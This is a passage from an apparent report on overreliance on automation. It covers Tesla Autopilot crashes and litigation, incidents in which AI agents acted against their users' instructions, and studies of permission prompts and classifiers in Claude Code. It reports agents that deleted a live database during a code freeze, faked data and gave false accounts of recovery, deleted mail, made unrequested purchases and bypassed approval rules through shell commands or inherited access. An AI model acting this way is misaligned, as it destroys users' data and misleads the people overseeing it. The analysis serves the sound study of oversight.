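The demonstration had almost the opposite effects. It made little difference to what people said the car could do, but those who had watched a researcher use the system on the road were significantly less likely than the others to take the wheel within four seconds. They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had watched the video. Seeing the system work for a few miles apparently made people more relaxed.

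The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the training materials changed along with it. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, yet the group still overestimated the system.

### The Florida crash of 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit the side of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and the crash killed the driver, who was alone. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs his trip from the car's data.

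Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. It measured the turning force on the wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. The car displayed the message "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. The driver always touched the wheel before a second, louder chime was due. At one point Autopilot went nearly six minutes without detecting his hands.

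The truck driver should have given way, but the NTSB calculated that the view along the road allowed the Tesla driver about 10.4 seconds to respond. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. Autopilot didn't react either, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise crossing traffic. Wang and colleagues also found that supervision lapsed while the system performed as expected in some of their incidents with AI agents.

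The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. The owner's manual said that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The car still let him use Autosteer on a road with crossings.

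"Overreliance" is partly a claim about what the driver believed, and there is little evidence for it. He could not tell investigators what he had expected from the car, as the Asiana pilots could about the autothrottle, and the data don't show where he was looking. His responses to the seven warnings suggest he knew that the car required a hand on the wheel, which counts against his having taken it for a fully self-driving car. He may have thought that it would brake for a truck. Or he may have known that it might not and accepted the risk, since he had eight speeding violations in about five years and had set the cruise control 9 mph above the limit. His attention may also have drifted, as it did for many participants in the complacency experiments, who knew that they were supposed to be monitoring.

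Three years later, another Tesla driver died in a similar collision with a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB again cited overreliance on automation and this time also blamed Tesla for failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

### Whether the name, the belief or smooth performance is to blame

In a comment on the Williston report, NTSB board member Christopher Hart worried that the name "Autopilot" would make drivers think the system was handling everything, so they could stop paying attention.

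Both steps have some experimental support. Teoh's survey shows that a name alone can affect what people think is safe. For the step from belief to inattention, Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), who gave drivers introductory materials designed to raise or lower their trust in an automated car. Drivers in the high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road, responded more slowly when the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash. But the simulated car was at Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away, so some of the extra time looking away was legitimate use.

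Smooth performance may instead explain both the belief and the inattention. Before driving, 27% of Singer and Jenness's DriveAssist group wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high. After half an hour on a quiet highway, 62% did. The drive had not tested this expectation, and their training had stressed the system's limits. In an earlier study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road.

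Experience can also correct a belief. In a simulator study, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave some of their 51 participants a description of adaptive cruise control that left out its problems. Over three drives, those participants trusted the system less and less, and their beliefs about it became more accurate. Singer and Jenness suggest that the drivers in their own study didn't improve because they rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong.

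How often drivers face such situations depends on the system and the road. When AAA (2025) tested partial automation systems in traffic, it recorded a problem every 2.3 miles on average with systems that require hands on the wheel, and every 7.2 miles with hands-free ones. The most common problem was a poor response to a vehicle cutting in. Drivers of hands-free systems therefore get fewer reminders that the car needs them, which might be one reason Super Cruise users were so comfortable.

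Drivers may also miss the reminders they do get. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard display while a partial automation system was driving. Even with some training, most struggled to understand when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was still out of range. The display showed them this information, just as the word HOLD was displayed to the Asiana crew.

The name "Autopilot" probably matters most before someone has driven the car, after which experience matters more. This is an inference from short studies. A firmer answer would require following new owners for months and recording what they believed and where they looked while driving.

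### The Benavides verdict

Courts have had to assign responsibility without such a study. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

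In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the word "Autopilot" itself showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*). Tesla argued that the driver's negligence caused the crash, not the car's design (CBT News, *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*). It also objected that the jury should not have heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot (Electrek, 2026).

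People drop phones in ordinary cars too, so McGee's belief about Autopilot matters only if, without that belief, he would have left the phone on the floor or slowed down before reaching for it. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame, but that figure doesn't show how much was for the name, for Musk's claims or for the design.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several outside groups filed briefs supporting it in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes one that argues against a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks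 court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Chamber lists the appeal as pending.

### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023, and its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) sets out the case. Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and its website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not do. The DMV did not have to prove that a name had caused any crash.

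An administrative law judge agreed with the DMV, writing that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot" to avoid suspension. Tesla did so, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

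Particle News reports that Tesla sued that same month to have the decision set aside, arguing that the DMV had known about the names for years and never proved that they confused consumers. The suit appears to be unresolved.

The research helps each side a little. Teoh's survey is good evidence that "Autopilot" misleads people who know nothing else about the system. But Tesla's customers do see other information, and all but two of Singer and Jenness's drivers understood their role even when the system was called AutonoDrive. The DMV could reply that many of those drivers still overestimated what the car would do. In a separate class action over its self-driving claims, Tesla argues that nothing shows every buyer in the class saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

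### Monitoring the driver and limiting the system

One remedy that could work whatever the driver believes is to warn inattentive drivers sooner. In the Williston car, the first warning came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 mph. After the crash, Tesla cut the delay to two minutes when there was no vehicle ahead and three when there was, and made Autosteer unavailable for up to an hour after a driver ignored three warnings.

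The new delay might not have helped the Williston driver. He last used the controls 111 seconds before the impact, and for most of that time the car detected no vehicle ahead. A two-minute delay counted from that action would have ended nine seconds after the impact. The NTSB also described a United Nations rule, then due to take effect in 2018, that required a warning after 15 seconds. Counted from the same action, that warning would have come about a minute and a half before the crash.

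But an earlier warning might only have led him to touch the wheel again. The NTSB concluded that steering force was a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Cameras aimed at the driver's face come closer to measuring attention. TechSpot describes an AAA test of four cars, two with such cameras and two that relied on the steering wheel. The camera systems were much better at detecting and limiting disengagement, and kept drivers engaged for up to five times as long, although testers could get around both kinds of system to some extent. A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

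Super Cruise used a camera to monitor drivers, and its users were still the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Monitoring evidently doesn't correct this attitude, but it may limit how far drivers can act on it. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users told IIHS that their system had switched off and would not restart at least once. Some of them were confusing a temporary pause with a lockout, but the figure suggests that many drivers had ignored warnings until the system locked them out. Most of those who had received attention reminders said the reminders made them feel safer.

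Carmakers can also let drivers share the steering. Some systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, stay on when the driver makes small steering adjustments, and IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that this could help. Autopilot's lane centring switched off when the driver steered, so drivers who wanted to keep using it had a reason not to steer.

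In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Super Cruise already had this limit and did not turn on outside its mapped highways. The same restriction on Autopilot would have left the Williston driver to steer for himself on that road, regardless of what he believed about the car.

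## Agents that acted when their users expected them to wait

Some users of AI agents have expected an agent to hold back when nothing was stopping it from acting. Drivers who overestimated Autopilot made the opposite error, expecting the car to do things it could not do. Jason Lemkin, whose company lost a database in July 2025, and Summer Yue, whose inbox an agent started clearing in February 2026, had both told their agents in plain words not to act, and both published accounts of what happened.

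### Replit and the code freeze

Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for software founders. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and publishes software from plain-language descriptions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) is based on his posts. He had a prototype within hours, and on 17 July he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used". The next day he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and false reports. He then found that it had deleted his app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

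Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was not to change anything without his approval. According to SaaStr's own account, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register quotes his remark about the eleven warnings next to a different fault, the agent's creation of 4,000 fictional people, so some or all of the warnings may have been about fake data rather than the freeze.

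He also believed that the agent was working on a test copy. SaaStr admits that it never occurred to the company that the test and live versions shared "the same single database". Replit apps worked this way at the time, and the agent had direct access to the database. This was a mistake about granted autonomy, and it mattered more than any mistake about the freeze, because with separate databases an agent that ignored the freeze could have destroyed only test data.

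Lemkin learned of the deletion too late to stop it. In one post, he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". The agent then told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that a rollback, which restores an app to a previous state, was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

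Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, NDTV reports, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode where users can plan with the agent without it changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. But the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach the live one when the user publishes. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection then depends on how carefully the user reads the request.

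The problem with code freezes was harder to fix. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and reported that the agent broke another one seconds later. In its account, SaaStr also doubts that the planning mode will truly enforce a freeze.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini in her home and took orders through a messaging app. She had tried the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). With her real inbox, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026).

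Yue's real inbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software running the agent compacts it, replacing earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version. According to Yue, the shorter version left out her instruction.

The agent began deleting mail. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them annotated "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

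Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues say it deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Unlike the Asiana crew, Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and tried to intervene, but the control in her hand didn't work. She had misjudged the agent earlier, when she took weeks of good behaviour as evidence that it would wait. The test inbox had never been large enough to trigger compaction, so the trial showed only that the agent followed an instruction that was still in its context.

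The agent could run commands on the computer and delete mail. A version of OpenClaw's security documentation from after the incident describes running commands without approval prompts as the default for a single trusted user and calls this "intentional UX" (user experience). Yue may have had different settings.

She called the episode a "rookie mistake". Within days, a test release of OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that make the software halt the agent. Both match messages she had sent, although the release notes don't mention her. Before that change, those messages probably reached the model as ordinary conversation, if they reached it at all. A stop phrase still works only if it is the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" may not work.

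### Why an instruction is not a lock

An instruction to wait is only part of the text that the model processes when it generates its next step. Wang and colleagues call it "a request the agent weighs against others". Users can therefore feel they have blocked an action that the agent can still take. A permission setting does block the action, because ordinary program code outside the model refuses it whatever the model produces. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* gives the example of a read-only session, in which OpenClaw removes its own tools for editing and writing files and refuses any attempt to run a command.

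Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. The model ignored an instruction in 38 of these reports, and compaction removed an instruction from the model's context in 28, with some reports in both groups. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but not the second, since it can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

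Permissions fail too, often because they are broader than the user thinks. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete data, and the agent wiped the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

A restriction may also cover only one way of reaching a file. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the rules applied to an agent's built-in tools but not to commands it ran in the computer's shell. An agent blocked from reading a file with its built-in tool could print the same file with a standard shell command. Filters that search for dangerous commands have a similar weakness, because there are too many ways to delete a file to list them all.

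People are tempted to turn off safeguards that get in the way of their work. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Yue's agent ran commands both to search her inbox and to delete mail from it, so she could not simply have used a read-only session. She would have needed to give the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it.

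### Eggs, photographs and a cloud service

Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, but it used his grocery logins to buy them too. Wang and colleagues observe that the same request would have produced a list if Operator could only report what it found.

Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which a user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a computer, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. They do not report what the user had approved, so the agent may have deleted the folder without permission, or the user may have permitted the deletion without realising it.

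Amazon disputes the cause of the third incident, which involved its coding agent Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro make changes on its own in December 2025. Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, which took down a service in mainland China for 13 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems.

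Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI". It says that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region, that no customers inquired about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that a spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This change is hard to reconcile with the claim that Kiro had bypassed an existing two-person rule, unless that rule had gaps.

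Amazon's explanation doesn't rule out an error by the agent. Someone gave a role too much access, and Kiro chose a drastic repair that this access allowed. But the engineers may not have expected Kiro to wait. According to The Stack, an Amazon employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let Kiro resolve the issue "without intervention".

### Mistaken users and disobedient agents

If an agent acts when its user expected it to wait, the user may have underestimated its independence, the agent may have disobeyed an instruction, or both. These problems need different remedies. Better information could correct a user's mistaken belief about a shared database, but an agent that breaks rules needs retraining or an enforced restriction.

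Fowler's case is mostly agent error, since Operator broke OpenAI's own rule about asking before a purchase. Yue's is closer to a misjudgment by the user. If her explanation is right, the agent no longer had the instruction when it started deleting, so it was not disobeying. Its actions after 6:01 are harder to classify, because the screenshot doesn't show whether the model received her messages and carried on regardless, or whether the messages were waiting while it finished its work.

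Lemkin's case contains both, since he was wrong about the database and the agent broke the freeze. It is less clear that he trusted the freeze. By 18 July he had caught the agent producing false reports, and he repeated his order in capital letters, which people usually do when they suspect an order is being ignored. Enthusiasm may explain his behaviour better than trust does. He had put more than 100 hours into the project in nine days, and he went back to Replit on 19 July, the day after he reported the deletion, when he can't have believed that the agent reliably followed his instructions.

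The agents' confessions do little to explain why they acted, because a language model can produce a fitting apology once the user has described the offence, whatever the actual cause. Replit's agent said that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but it was also wrong about the rollback. Yue's agent told her "I violated it", referring to an instruction that it had probably lost. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent apologised in 21%, gave a false account in 11%, and carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in the remaining 68%.

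### What changes as autonomy rises

Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures and compared them by level of autonomy. They coded autonomy as low if the user directed the work or took part in it and was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. They based this on the role the user actually held when things went wrong, even if the product's designers had intended a different one. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on the level of autonomy (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

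The twelve types of failure occur at three stages: while the agent is working, after something has gone wrong, and over long use. Three types from the first stage are the most relevant to users who expected an agent to wait.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | What changes as autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | The agent oversteps by taking unrequested actions, not just within a single output |
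| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | The user loses sight of whole stretches of work, not just one action or setting |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | The user depends on limits set in advance, with fewer chances to correct the agent along the way |

When an AI tool with little autonomy oversteps, the result can be limited to a bad edit. For example, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A highly autonomous agent can overstep in ways that affect people who never used it. After the volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected code from an agent built on OpenClaw, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

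Wang and colleagues' definition of a boundary violation covers both agents that did more than the user asked and cases where users could not tell what an agent was able to access or do. The 261 incidents therefore include, in unknown proportions, agents that overreached and users who underestimated what they had let an agent access or do, two errors that this section has tried to separate.

Limited visibility means that users can't tell what an agent is doing, has done or will do next. At low autonomy, they typically missed a single event. For example, a woman in Portland didn't know that her Alexa speaker had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees until the employee told the couple. The Cowork user, by contrast, missed an entire clean-up. Some users also couldn't see pending actions. In one case, an attacker queued instructions for a trading agent,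 and nobody noticed until the agent had transferred about $106,000 in cryptocurrency.

Insufficient control means users can't easily pause, redirect or limit an agent. In one low-autonomy case, a man in Germany could not use his phone to stop his Alexa from playing loud music at 2 am, and the police had to enter his apartment and unplug it. In a high-autonomy case, Replit's agent broke a code freeze. Wang and colleagues note that the controls that finally worked were usually outside the channel people used to direct the agent. Yue, for example, had to stop her agent from her Mac mini.

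The common factor in their account is how long the agent works between points of human involvement. If the interval is short, the user can still reject a wrong answer, but if it is long, the agent may already have changed files, spent money or affected other people before anyone looks. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy.

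The other counts, like the total for boundary violations, depend on what the press reported, so they don't show how common such failures are. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so newer products may explain some of the differences. The search also missed incidents that were in the repositories. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the total.

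### When users had given up the check

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports. About 70% are issues that people filed on the software platform GitHub, which include smaller mishaps than the press covers. But 83 of the reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm, and people who lost nothing had little reason to file a report, so this collection can't be used to calculate a failure rate either.

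User review was a factor in 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often through a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the user had to judge a request that did not show what the action would do (six reports involved both). For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

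People who switch approvals off usually know that the agent will no longer ask before acting, though they may underestimate the damage it could do. Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice mainly to the burden of answering hundreds of requests in a session. Users who face an uninformative request correctly believe that the agent is waiting for their approval, but they cannot tell what they are allowing, even if they read every word.

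Zhong and colleagues built a remedy that relies less on the instruction or the request. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it asks before the agent opens sensitive files. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less. A system like this could have kept the family photographs recoverable until someone reviewed the clean-up. It would not have protected Lemkin's database or Yue's email, because the agents reached those through online services, not as local files.

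## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the habit of approving

Lemkin and Yue told their agents to wait, but nothing in the software enforced the instruction. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the software does enforce the wait, because a command that needs approval can't run until the user answers a permission prompt. But users approve nearly every prompt, and paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones that Anthropic showed them.

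### What a prompt shows

According to Anthropic's documentation, a permission prompt shows what Claude is about to do and lets the user allow the action, refuse it, or tell Claude Code not to ask again about actions of that kind.

If the action is a command, the user has to judge a piece of code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products use more informative formats, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, for other kinds of approval. Uninformative prompts contributed to some of the file damage described in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

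In auto mode, most of these decisions pass to a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A status bar shows which mode is active, and users can switch back to Manual.

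Anthropic lets the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. File reading and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier's fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower check reasons about whatever the filter flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

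### The trial with 1,053 testers

In its announcement, Anthropic also reported a trial that compared the classifier with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text had changed.

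The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands the classifier missed at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16. They caught six, which suggests that these commands were hard for people to spot too.

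Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but so could differences between testers, because those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

### Approval in ordinary use

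Anthropic says that outside the trial, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to read than a command and gives users more to disagree with, so many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. Still, they show that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. The difference also fits Anthropic's earlier finding that people make most of the decisions about what Claude Code should do but few of the decisions about how to do it.

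In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, such as one allowing every Python command, since a Python program can run other commands. A user with the Python rule may think it much narrower than it is, and so underestimate the autonomy they have granted. Anthropic counted these rules but didn't report what users thought the rules allowed.

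A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts altogether. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study of 16 agent users, found that 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

Anthropic also compared harm in the two modes, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

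This comparison is less informative than the trial. Users chose their own modes, so the groups may have differed in experience or in how risky their work was. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even with the same amount of harm. Because many users had rules that let commands through, some harmful commands in manual sessions may never have produced a prompt.

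### What the testers might have been thinking

The testers were not working in their own code, so someone who thought the study's environment was disposable could approve a destructive command without being careless. People may look more closely when something valuable is at risk. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of practitioners said they oversaw an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

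Nobody measured what the testers believed about the agent, and they could have approved the command for different reasons. One may have thought that Claude would never propose anything dangerous, which is a belief about its competence. Another may have assumed that Claude Code would block a dangerous command even after approval, and so misjudged what the agent could do. A third may have had no particular belief and clicked out of habit.

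Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. People who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught the same share of dangerous ones as the testers did. If the testers rejected only about 3% of harmless prompts, as users do in ordinary work, they could at least tell some dangerous commands from harmless ones.

Anthropic ran the trial while preparing a product change, and the trial's clear-cut commands suit a classifier. In the company's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Independent stress tests with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), have also found actions that auto mode should have stopped. But a split of 800 to 6 is too lopsided to be due to chance. It is unclear how much of that gap would remain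 if people were reviewing commands in code they cared about.

### When dangerous commands are rare

People are far better at catching dangerous commands when they expect them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed a public browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands, while the testers in Anthropic's trial missed 86% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

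Many of the players were probably interested in security, and the commands in the two studies differed. Even so, the gap suggests that people often approve commands they can recognise as dangerous.

Knowledge and attention both mattered in the game. The command that players missed most often, "npm run analyze", looks routine but runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and a log just above the prompt displayed the script. Nearly 65% of players approved the command anyway. They may not have read the log, or may not have understood it.

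Players' vigilance also led them to block harmless commands. For example, they refused a command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

This trade-off gets much worse when threats are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches two-thirds of threats and wrongly refuses a fifth of harmless commands. Among 1,000 commands in the game, 340 would be threats, and the reviewer would catch about 227 of them while wrongly refusing 132 harmless commands. If only one command in 1,000 were a threat, the same reviewer would wrongly refuse about 200 harmless commands and have a two-thirds chance of catching the threat. That is about 300 wrong refusals for every threat caught, so a sensible reviewer would approve more readily and miss more threats.

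A check is also worth less time when harm is rare. If the chance of harm is one in 1,000, the loss would be 500 minutes and a check has an 80% chance of catching the problem, the check is worth 24 seconds by the calculation at the start of the report. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, it is worth about four seconds. A user who spends only a moment on each prompt may be responding reasonably to those odds, unless the possible loss is much larger than a day's work.

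In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, which is close to the rate in the game, where a similar proportion of actions should have been stopped.

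But the overreach in Yan's experiment was often mild, and participants might have welcomed it. When the assistant proposed to call the airport and confirm a flight, 88% of these participants said yes. Only 35% let it read private messages.

Yan's participants also reported feeling a high degree of control in all three versions of the experiment, including one in which they set rules in advance and about 60% of the overreach went ahead. Answering prompts and setting rules may therefore make people feel in control even when they let much of the overreach through.

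### What experienced users do instead

Claude Code users rely less on prompts as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of usage, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

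Anthropic attributes this to a change in how experienced users supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a user who has turned off every prompt may still oversee Claude well.

The interruptions only partly support this. When Anthropic used Claude to classify why users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue on their own. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to do it, so it could not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent wiped in about nine seconds.

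Another possible explanation for the rise in auto-approval is that the users who remain differ from those who leave. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning. Suppose 20% of new users always auto-approve, the other 80% never do, and nobody changes. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who get there.

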